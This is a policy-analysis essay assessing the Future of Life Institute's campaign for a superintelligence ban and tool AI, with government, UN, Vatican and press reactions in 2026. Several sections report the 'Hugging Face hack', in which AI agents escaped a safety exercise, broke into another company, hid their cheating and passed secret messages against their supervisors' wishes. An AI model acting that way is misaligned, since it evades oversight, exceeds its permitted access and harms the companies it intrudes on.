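It is fairer to judge the campaign by what FLI wanted from it. Aguirre told Cardinal & Pine that the public had to "demand change from the government". If Hardin was right that large majorities in the five states supported regulation, there were few people left to persuade. The advertisements had to get supporters to press for laws, for example by calling legislators' offices. FLI does not seem to have published a count of such calls or named a bill in the five states that passed because of the campaign.

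FLI could have tested cheaply whether its advertisements worked. It advertised in Iowa but not in Nebraska, so it could have surveyed people in both states in January and again in April, asking how much AI regulation mattered to them and whether they had contacted anyone about it. A larger change in Iowa would have been decent evidence of an effect. Advertising in randomly chosen television markets within a single state would have provided better evidence, because Iowa and Nebraska differ in other ways.

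## How have governments and politicians responded?

No government appears to have adopted a prohibition on superintelligence or a policy favouring tool AI. The furthest a prohibition has got is a bill in the US Congress, which is very unlikely to pass soon. Governments have been much more willing to take up narrower causes that FLI also supports, such as protecting children from chatbots, testing models before release and keeping weapons under human control. Working with FLI on one of these causes does not mean that an official has endorsed the ban. The Trump administration rejects calls to slow down and treats superintelligence as a race that the United States should win.

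### The Hugging Face hack

An accident at OpenAI led many politicians to take up the subject. In July 2026 the public learned that more than 1,000 AI agents had escaped from a safety exercise there. The agents got onto the internet on their own and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to an assignment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' wishes.

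According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, the agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, including one that read "We should obey collective", and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Sanders's office added that Anthropic and Meta had also admitted that their systems hacked into other companies.

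The hack is a better argument for tool AI than for a ban on superintelligence, which would not have prevented it because the agents were not superintelligent. Aguirre requires a tool to stay under meaningful human control, and OpenAI did not have that control over a thousand agents whose escape it failed to notice for nearly two weeks. Politicians mostly responded by asking for a ban, a pause or better testing, and hardly any of them asked for tool AI.

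### A bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president said the model might qualify as AGI. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The best-known political figures to sign FLI's Statement, Bannon, Rice, Robinson and Mullen, had all left office before they signed, when supporting a ban carries much less political risk.

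Sanders and Casar published the details on 23 September. The comparison below draws on their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and on Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

| | FLI's Statement | The Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| What it would ban | AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks | AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
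| When the ban ends | When scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and there is strong public buy-in | Never |
| Less capable systems | No restrictions | A pause on advanced AI until a new federal department sets rules, then federal approval before deployment |
| Penalties | None specified | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |

The word "match" could make the bill far broader than the Statement, even under the looser definition in FLI's press release, which requires AI to outperform all humans at only most tasks. In March 2025 Aguirre thought OpenAI's o1 already did a broad range of tasks about as well as an ordinary person, so a court could read the summary as a ban on products that millions of people use. The bill's definition also covers any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level, which resembles Aguirre's test for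 autonomy.

Casar presumably does not want to ban today's chatbots. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke with excitement about "medical breakthroughs". But the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, something existing models can already do. The sponsors' summary does not mention tools, and they would need to narrow the definitions a good deal before the bill allowed most of what FLI calls tools.

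The bill's ban is also permanent, unlike the one in FLI's Statement. If scientists agreed that a particular superintelligence was safe and most people wanted it, the Statement would allow a company to build it, but the builders would still go to prison under the bill. FLI's 2025 poll found roughly equal public support for the two positions.

Cappelletti reports that some AI company employees have endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. However, even some campaigners think it goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but that his group preferred "a more measured approach".

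Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules. That Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. The sponsors could reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, but Trump could veto it.

Other members of Congress have engaged with FLI or its texts but have not gone as far. In March 2026 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders proposed a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes a safety law. They called this "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), and the bill appears to cite FLI's Statement in support. Senator Marsha Blackburn was on the programme of FLI's Pro-Human Assembly, but she is better known for defending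 the right of states to regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. FLI has also reached senators through Sanders, who held a private briefing on the dangers of AI shortly before the Assembly. Max Tegmark seems to have been one of the experts, judging by the web address of an article linked in *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026).

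### Trump's off-switch

Trump has agreed with the Future of Life Institute (FLI) on one point, that there should be an AI "kill switch". Asked about one in an interview that Fox Business broadcast on 15 April 2026, he answered "there should be", according to FLI's *Communications* page. FLI published a statement the next day on his "support" for the idea, and announced in its newsletter that Trump "endorses an AI kill switch".

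Three words are weak evidence for that. FLI's programme does include an off-switch, since the Pro-Human Declaration requires that people be able to shut down powerful systems promptly. But someone can want an off-switch and still want to build superintelligence as fast as possible. Aguirre expects that an off-switch would not work on a superintelligence.

Three weeks after the interview, Aguirre welcomed a White House working group on AI as "a recognition that Big Tech cannot self-regulate". He was too optimistic, because by September Trump was opposing new government oversight while the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were asking for it, Cappelletti reports.

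The administration has also tried to stop states from writing their own rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a federal law to override them. The proposed federal law would not override state child safety laws. Child safety is therefore a relatively safe subject for governors, and it is the issue on which FLI found an official partner.

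### Florida and other states

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, a Republican, had already defended the right of states to regulate AI when he issued an order to state agencies in March 2026. The order set up the closest working relationship that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has announced with any American government. FLI's *Media room* describes two products, both dealing with companion apps: a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI.

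These measures are modest and probably useful. A counsellor who knows how such apps work may ask a suicidal teenager better questions. The form could give Florida a record of how often people report being hurt by these products and in what ways, which most governments lack, although self-selected reports can't show how common a harm is. FLI does not appear to have published the number of counsellors trained or reports received.

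Neither product is a policy on tool AI, since neither places duties on developers or favours one type of system over another. A companion app that talks and then waits for an answer is not autonomous by Aguirre's test, so many of the systems that worry Florida officials would count as tools. In Aguirre's terms, the state is responding to the race for attachment rather than to efforts to build superintelligence.

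Florida later opened a criminal investigation of an AI company. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called the investigation the first of its kind. Criminal liability is one of FLI's demands, but this does not show that the partnership led to the case.

Other states have gone further on the most capable models. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published by the New York State Assembly, the lead sponsors of what they describe as the three strongest state laws called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all". Two weeks later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed the bill FLI advertised for in 2024, signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Newsom and the sponsors are trying to make frontier development safer, which FLI also supports, but a company can comply with such laws and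 still work towards superintelligence.

### The EU's AI Act

FLI's best claim to have changed a law concerns the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by intended use, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so its developer could have escaped most of the Act's duties. FLI says it began lobbying to close this gap in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

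The final AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the EU presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Aguirre later chose the same number for his reporting threshold.

ChatGPT would probably have pushed lawmakers towards regulating general-purpose models anyway. But the outcome was not certain, since France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules with self-regulation in late 2023. It must have helped that negotiators had been discussing the issue for two years. Many others lobbied on the same side, and FLI's share of the credit is impossible to measure.

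The EU AI Act neither prohibits superintelligence nor favors tool AI. The Commission's first draft regulated AI by purpose, and FLI rightly argued that this would miss the most important systems. That argument is a little at odds with FLI's later slogan of "purpose-built" AI.

### The Vatican

Pope Leo XIV has come closer to FLI's language than any other head of state. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026, he called for robust regulation of AI and asked developers to work for the common good and not for profit, according to the Associated Press' *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026). FLI highlighted the sentence "Humanity must never be replaced or surpassed" in its newsletter, *Pope Leo XIV on AI*. The campaign also uses the word "replaced", and "surpassed" is close to a definition of superintelligence.

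FLI can't claim the encyclical as its work, though. Vatican officials declined to say who had contributed, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026), and the church had been talking to technology companies for a decade. The Vatican also invited Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, to the launch, which some critics took as a papal endorsement of the company. Brian Boyd, FLI's liaison to religious groups, saw it as recognition of Anthropic's prominence in the field.

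On 30 October, the Pontifical Academy for Life and FLI jointly organised a day of discussion at the Vatican. Tegmark and Stuart Russell took part, and the Pope spoke. Tegmark said that the Vatican could help steer AI "onto a better pro-human path", according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*. Russell asked for systems "guaranteed to remain under control", which is close to Aguirre's definition of a tool.

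The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who attended Pope Leo's speech, quotes it in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026). Leo said people have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" applications of AI. He thought the decisive question was what purpose AI should serve, not what it can do, and he criticised those who see its development merely as a race.

This favors tool AI, but it is less clearly an argument for a ban, because people can reject one use of a model without rejecting the model itself. A hospital could decide not to replace its chaplain with an AI and still use the same model to read scans. Leo told the same audience that the "most urgent" challenge was to find international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026).

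### The UN week

World leaders met in New York for the opening of the UN General Assembly in the third week of September. On Monday, 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards on AI were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face hack, according to the account accompanying Aguirre's statement on the week.

That day Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, released a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. FLI has described this one document both as a declaration by 22 countries and as a call by heads of state. Its 22 signatories came from 20 countries, not 22, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, as Stubb's office explained in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*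 (2026). By the next day, 21 countries and the Commission had signed, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the original list. The leaders asked for three things:

- Companies should adopt open safety procedures, with mandatory testing before release and access for independent evaluators.
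- Governments should agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and convene governments "when capability thresholds are crossed".

They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". FLI could agree with that, but so could a developer who thinks a superintelligence would be controllable. They did not ask for a prohibition or a pause, and they did not mention tools.

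The proposals are also weaker than they sound. Companies would develop the "mandatory" tests, but the text does not specify who would require them. The new institution would convene governments only after a model had crossed a threshold. FLI made the same complaint about the companies' own scaling policies in 2024.

On Tuesday António Guterres used his farewell address as UN secretary-general to ask for the "responsible pacing" of AI and to warn against killer robots. Pacing means building the same systems more slowly, whereas FLI does not want companies to build superintelligence at all with present knowledge. AI developers were already using the word. In July more than 1,300 of them signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. They warned that they might be close to automating AI research.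 They wanted Washington to help develop the means of slowing down but, as Fortune (2026) noted, did not yet ask any company to do so.

In a speech to the General Assembly that day, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He said he would call the technology superintelligence, because "artificial" makes it sound fake, and told the delegates that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He also said the United States was well ahead of China and would stay ahead, Roll Call reports.

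This is the opposite of Aguirre's claim that superintelligence would absorb power rather than grant it. His case for an American ban depends on persuading the president that there is nothing to win, but after a year of FLI's campaigning, Trump had adopted its word and none of the argument. On 28 September the Pope told reporters that experts' concerns should be taken seriously and were not "fake news", an apparent rebuke of Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026).

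On Wednesday France convened the UN Security Council to hear from the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Altman said "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei asked governments to agree that nobody should let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Both also described the benefits of AI, and neither seems to have offered to stop developing it.

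The responses of three permanent members of the Council show how far it was from acting:

- **Britain** agreed with the executives. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that the companies were admitting that the world could not leave the problem to them. He promised to put control of AI at the centre of the G20 when Britain leads the group in 2027.
- **The United States** refused. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to set up new global governance. He invited allies to share in the benefits of American technology.
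- **China** avoided the question of limits. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against cliques and "digital hegemony" and told countries to promote open-source models, which Aguirre's rules would make very hard to release.

The United States can veto any binding decision of the Council, so its refusal ended the matter there. The Trump administration does not oppose every agreement, however. Trump met Xi Jinping that same week, and the United States and China also began their new dialogue on AI in September. The administration apparently objects much less to talking to one rival than to answering to an international body.

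FLI responded to the week's events by saying that pacing and coordination were welcome but not enough, and it demanded licensing, liability and a halt to recursive self-improvement. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had already asked for limits on recursive self-improvement, and Brakel cites him in support of FLI's own request. Türk's request is probably the closest any UN official came to FLI's position in September, though it concerns only one method of reaching superintelligence.

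FLI had more success that month with autonomous weapons, a cause it has worked on for much longer. It co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office and the International Committee of the Red Cross. According to FLI, ministers and UN officials there called for treaty negotiations to begin in November. Governments seem more willing to work publicly with FLI when it asks them to ban something specific that most of them do not depend on.

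### The Paris Call

On 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, followed up on the September meetings at the Élysée Palace with another declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They said they wanted to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", so they want people to use more AI with more confidence. The declaration does not suggest much interest in banning a class of AI.

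Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, also signed Macron's Paris Call, promising shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories set no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked teeth.

Only six countries signed the more detailed text: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All but France had already signed the September appeal, but about three-quarters of the appeal's signatory countries did not sign it. China and the United States did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

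### How much of this was FLI's doing?

FLI deserves the most credit for the projects in which it was a partner. Florida's curriculum and reporting form, the Vatican discussion and the weapons forum would probably have been different, or not existed at all, without it. Its work on the EU's AI Act is its most consequential contribution, but also one of the hardest to separate from other people's work.

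The events of September 2026 owe more to the Hugging Face hack. The scientific panel cited it, and Sanders gave it as a reason for his bill. In the Call, Stubb, Støre and the others referred to AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". Neither the Call nor Sanders's announcement mentions FLI, but this is weak evidence because politicians seldom thank campaigners. What they asked for is more informative. The companies' own chief executives also supported testing, common standards and incident reports. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, had already asked for international "red lines" on AI in September 2025, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. Because so many people were asking for much the same thing, a government's support for testing is very weak evidence of FLI's influence.

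The prohibition on superintelligence is much more distinctively FLI's, and of these official texts, only the Sanders–Casar bill contains it. Sanders announced the bill 12 days before he spoke at FLI's Assembly, so the event did not persuade him. The Statement may have, since it had made a ban a familiar demand almost a year earlier. But his announcement relies on other material, including the companies' own promises to stop if their technology became too dangerous. Other groups, such as ControlAI, had also been lobbying politicians for a ban. Sanders probably would not have proposed one that September without the hack. He might well have done so without FLI, though FLI probably made it easier for a senator to propose a ban.

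## How have the press and outside critics received the campaign?

Reporters have mostly described who supports FLI's campaign, and few of the main stories explain tool AI. Critics have paid more attention to the proposals. Some think a ban on superintelligence is too vague to become law. Others think that talk of superintelligence distracts people from the harm AI already does, or that AI companies can't build it.

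### Who signed

In 2023, press coverage of FLI's pause letter led with Elon Musk. Kahn (2023) named him and Steve Wozniak in the headline of his Fortune story, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Reuters also led with Musk in its first report, which KSL in Utah ran as *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*. But by a rough count, eight of Kahn's 19 paragraphs describe what FLI wanted, including watermarks on AI-generated content and new regulators. He also pointed out that FLI had not defined a model's "power" or explained how anyone would verify a pause.

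PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that some signatures on the letter were fake, including those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and that FLI began to verify new signatories.

When FLI released the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, press attention shifted from Musk to the celebrities and political opposites who had signed it. O'Brien (2025) spent nearly half the paragraphs of his Associated Press story, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak in*, on the signatories. He mentioned tools twice, once when summarising FLI's preamble and once when quoting the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported FLI's poll and defined superintelligence but did not mention tools.

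Futurism's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon, Just Signed* quotes Aguirre on "powerful AI tools" in its second-to-last paragraph. Earlier in the article, Harrison Dupré uses "tools" for the chatbots and image generators that she blames for misinformation, mental health crises and deaths. This is a problem for FLI because to most people "tool" simply means software.

The counts below are approximate because many paragraphs cover more than one subject. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) is about the Pro-Human Declaration.

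| Story | Paragraphs | Mainly about signatories | Mention tools as an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn, March 2023 | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| O'Brien, October 2025 | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| Nolan, October 2025 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Harrison Dupré, October 2025 | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Dawn, March 2026 | 14 | 5 | 0 |

FLI is partly responsible for this. It had no tool AI proposal in 2023, and in 2025 it gave reporters a 30-word statement and a long list of famous signatories, which was more interesting than the statement.

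Tegmark also wanted the coverage to help "stigmatize the race to superintelligence," which he told O'Brien was important until the US government steps in. Headlines about Prince Harry and Steve Bannon probably help with that, but they do much less to promote tool AI, because someone who reads only that the two men oppose superintelligence won't learn what they would build instead.

The Declaration gave reporters much more material, including a preamble about controllable tools. Dawn quotes Tegmark calling it "a very clear alternative" but describes the alternative only by listing a few rules for companies. The Verge's long article on the New Orleans meeting, which IFS excerpted, is almost entirely about the people who came and how well they got along. It does not mention superintelligence or the proposed ban on it. The only "tools" it mentions are Anthropic's, which it reports the United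 States used to assassinate Iran's ayatollah.

That article does describe how FLI built the coalition. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all backed the Asilomar principles in 2017, but FLI deliberately invited nobody from the industry to New Orleans. Emilia Javorsky of FLI told The Verge that companies come to dominate such meetings because of their size and money. The industry's absence makes it less surprising that 94% of those attending approved even the least popular position in the Declaration.

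The campaign has drawn some support from the industry. Harrison Dupré had named Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, among the notable people missing from the 2025 Statement. The Future of Life Institute now lists him near the top of the Declaration's signatories, alongside more than 900 other people and 313 organisations.

The Verge corrected its article because FLI had wrongly listed the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, as a signatory. Only the federation's Tech Institute had signed.

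### Profiles and school grades

Some outlets have written about FLI even when it had no new letter. The Wall Street Journal (2026) profiled Tegmark on 4 January. FLI told its subscribers that the profile covered the institute's origins and latest work.

TIME's *Max Tegmark* (2026), from the magazine's August list of the 100 most influential people in AI, includes one of the clearest short descriptions of tool AI in the press. Tegmark says people on the left and right support AI that cures cancer and helps them with "useful tools we're still in charge of". He contrasts this with AI that nobody can control, that is "romancing our kids" or that teaches terrorists to make biological weapons. The description is only two sentences long and combines three quite different complaints about AI, but it at least tells readers that FLI supports some kinds of AI.

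The Verge counted FLI among the "most authoritative voices" on AI safety, while Dawn called it "a well funded think tank" and noted that it has powerful enemies. Neither description makes clear that the institute is mainly a campaigning organisation.

TIME also reported on the AI Safety Index, in which FLI grades the biggest AI companies on safety and security. Anthropic came first in the summer 2026 edition with a C+. It had also come first with a C+ in summer 2025, although the models had become far more capable since then.

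The index is well suited to news coverage. A grade like C+ is easy to understand, reporters can compare rival companies, and each edition gives them a new story that doesn't need celebrities. It may also put some pressure on companies that care about their reputation.

FLI's grading of companies on how safely they develop AI fits rather awkwardly with the rest of its campaign. Grading suggests that a company could earn an A and carry on, whereas FLI thinks no company should build superintelligence with present knowledge. FLI is also campaigning against the companies it grades. Journalists should mention this when they report the grades, though it doesn't make the grades wrong.

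### Could anyone write the ban into law?

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, called the pause proposed in 2023 "a terrible idea". He wrote on Twitter that it was unrealistic without government enforcement, and that governments would set a terrible precedent by halting technologies they don't understand, Kahn reports.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, and others complained that the 2025 Statement lacked details on how to carry out a moratorium, which they thought would be very difficult. According to the Center for AI Safety, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that statements of consensus are valuable because they motivate people to work out the details.

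Other defenders thought the critics were applying a double standard. *AI 140 Trying to Hold the Line* sarcastically sums up the critics' position as saying that we mustn't call for a ban without knowing how to do it safely, so we should build superintelligence without knowing how to do that safely. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the lack of a plan as a reason to go ahead, though it doesn't supply a plan.

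Ball and Tegmark argued about the problem at length in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, an episode of Shapira's podcast Doom Debates. Ball asked the audience to imagine an AI that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up many sciences, including AI research, and is better than anyone at law and programming. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it could exist without the dangers that worry Tegmark, but a law against superintelligence might well ban it.

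Ball also worried that a ban could create a monopoly. He argued that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe just by thinking about it, so somebody would have to build at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do that, and he worried that group might become a global government cartel.

Tegmark surprised him by saying that the law would not need to define superintelligence. Governments could treat AI like medicines, he said. A company would have to show independent experts that its system was safe enough, and more powerful systems would require more proof. A system that might overthrow the government would fail. He also gave the example of nuclear power, where a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building.

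Ball pointed out that this is a licensing regime, not a ban. He also doubted that it would work. Aviation regulators check that turbine blades and other parts meet technical standards, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. A general-purpose AI can't be divided into parts and checked in the same way. He argued that a regulator with authority over everything such a system might do would also attract people who want to block useful technology to protect their jobs or businesses.

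Tegmark's answer is good, but it changes the proposal. A licensing agency would replace the "broad scientific consensus" in the Statement with the judgment of its own experts. It would also drop the Statement's other condition, "strong public buy-in", since drug regulators don't ask whether the public wants a medicine to exist. His defence works better for Aguirre's tiers and FLI's later demands for licensing than for the Statement.

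Tegmark also got his main example badly wrong. He said that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The usual estimate is about 10,000 affected babies worldwide. Very few were American because the US regulator had refused to approve the drug, which would have been a much better argument for his position.

Events since the debate have supported both men's arguments. AI's mathematical results of 2026 came years before the date Ball had given, so useful systems can come close to what a careless law would forbid. But Ball had also said he didn't think companies would release a model that seemed likely to be extremely dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from an exercise inside OpenAI, so caution about releases would not have stopped them.

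Alexander was right that details would follow, since Sanders and Casar proposed their bill within a year. But the bill's broad definition of superintelligence has the problem Ball predicted.

### Present harms

The sharpest criticism of the 2023 letter came from researchers whose work it cited. One of its citations was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper on the risks of large language models whose authors include Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that FLI had treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and set priorities that benefit its own supporters. She added that ignoring harms happening now "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

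The paper's four listed authors then published a joint response. They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause”*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, attributes the harms of automated systems to the people and corporations that deploy them. The four wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

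Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher FLI had cited, told Reuters that AI could worsen the risks of nuclear war and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that the letter would help the companies it was supposed to regulate. He was more worried that existing models, once connected to the internet, would make mistakes that cost people money or injured them, Kahn reports.

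Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing researchers for one sentence did not imply that they endorsed the letter. Citing work this way is normal academic practice, but FLI was careless not to expect a dispute over this particular paper.

Harrison Dupré made the same complaint about the 2025 Statement, objecting that FLI had not made clear how much damage AI can do without being superintelligent. Less than five months later, FLI released a Declaration that is largely about such damage.

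The Declaration addresses much of the criticism. In 2023 Kahn quoted Bender's list of the real risks: concentrated power, systems of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and, through energy use, to nature. The Declaration's principles on concentrated power address the first of these. Its mandatory labels for AI-generated content, which Dawn mentions, and its criminal penalties for executives cover much of what *Stochastic Parrots* meant by transparency and accountability. Meredith Whittaker's endorsement suggests that the change won over at least some sceptics.

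Other parts of the critique are still unanswered. None of the five headings is about discrimination, and no principle covers data centres, which use most of the energy that Bender was worried about. FLI is mainly concerned about workers whom AI may replace, whereas the critics were also worried about how companies treat the people whose labour goes into AI.

FLI also held to the idea that critics disliked most, that AI may soon exceed people at nearly everything. But the charge of hype was stronger in 2023 than it is now. O'Brien reports that as late as October 2025, mathematicians ridiculed an OpenAI researcher for claiming that ChatGPT had solved open problems when it had only found published answers. A year later, AI was actually solving such problems. A warning can be true even if it is also good advertising for the companies.

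### Is superintelligence out of reach?

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport agrees with FLI about what AI companies should do but disagrees about almost everything else. He wrote it after several Anthropic employees said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years.

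Newport thinks nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or even whether it is possible. He says making language models bigger won't be nearly enough and many key inventions are missing. The companies expect their models to find those inventions, which he dismisses as an idea futurists have been promoting since the 1960s.

But he thinks the *belief* in superintelligence is dangerous, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way. He blames this for the Hugging Face hack, arguing that OpenAI removed the restrictions on an ordinary kind of AI agent because it was desperate to do well on a hacking test.

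Newport's alternative sounds much like tool AI. He wants companies to make useful products and follow sensible safety rules in their research. He also points out that some of the best AI systems, such as those that predict protein structures or drive cars, have little to do with large language models, so governments could slow OpenAI and Anthropic without stopping progress in AI. He reached this position without accepting FLI's main premise, which suggests that the case for tool AI depends less on superintelligence than FLI's argument does.

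If Newport is right, a ban on superintelligence would have no effect, good or bad, but rules on how companies test their agents would still be worth having. A good part of FLI's programme could therefore be justified even if FLI is wrong about superintelligence.

Newport's technical claim looks weak, though. One reader replied that between early 2026 and September, the best models had gone from scoring 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, to solving it completely. Another thought that such tests don't measure real intelligence. The results in mathematics are harder to dismiss, since no one had put the answers in a test. AI systems were also already doing some of the companies' research by then, so the process that Newport calls a fantasy had at least begun. This doesn't prove that superintelligence is close, but he needs more evidence to be so confident that it is many inventions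 away.

### Money and motives

Journalists asked from the start who was paying for the campaign. In 2023 the answer seemed to be Musk, who had his own reasons to want OpenAI to slow down. A Reuters story carried by KSL cited the European Union's register of lobbyists in reporting that the Musk Foundation was one of FLI's main funders. PC Gamer reported that the foundation gave €3.5 million in 2021 and was the largest listed donor.

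This was misleading. Vitalik Buterin's gift the same year brought in more than 100 times as much, so it must have been missing from the register. Reuters later corrected a story to call the Musk Foundation a major donor to FLI rather than its primary donor.

Tegmark told Reuters it was "quite hilarious" to suppose the letter was Musk's attempt to hold back a competitor, and said Musk had no part in drafting it. It was reasonable to suspect Musk, who, as O'Brien notes, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time. But the suspicion is a poor explanation of FLI's behaviour, because FLI has since asked for a ban that would also bind Musk's company.

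By 2026 the criticism had changed, and Dawn reported that major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House dismissed FLI's work as "AI doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China. The same article mentions FLI's wealth and its $8 million advertising campaign, and a reader could easily conclude that a pressure group had paid to create a movement.

People in the coalition deny this. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show who attended the New Orleans meeting, told The Verge that nobody can engineer a pro-human movement, with money or anything else, and that it can only be inspired. Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union said her union and FLI had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". The union already had guidelines for AI in schools, and she helped draft the Declaration although she couldn't get to New Orleans.

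Weingarten's account is the more convincing of the two. A union with its own members, income and policies doesn't need FLI's money to object to chatbots in classrooms, and it can leave if FLI's aims no longer suit it. Javorsky's answer, that a poll had shown the principles to be popular with ordinary people, is weaker because FLI commissioned the poll. The Verge names the polling firm as Tavern Research.

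Her reason for keeping companies out of the New Orleans meeting also applies to FLI. If the organisation with the most money tends to dominate a meeting, then FLI, which chose the guests and wrote the preamble, probably had more influence over the Declaration than a church or a parents' group did.
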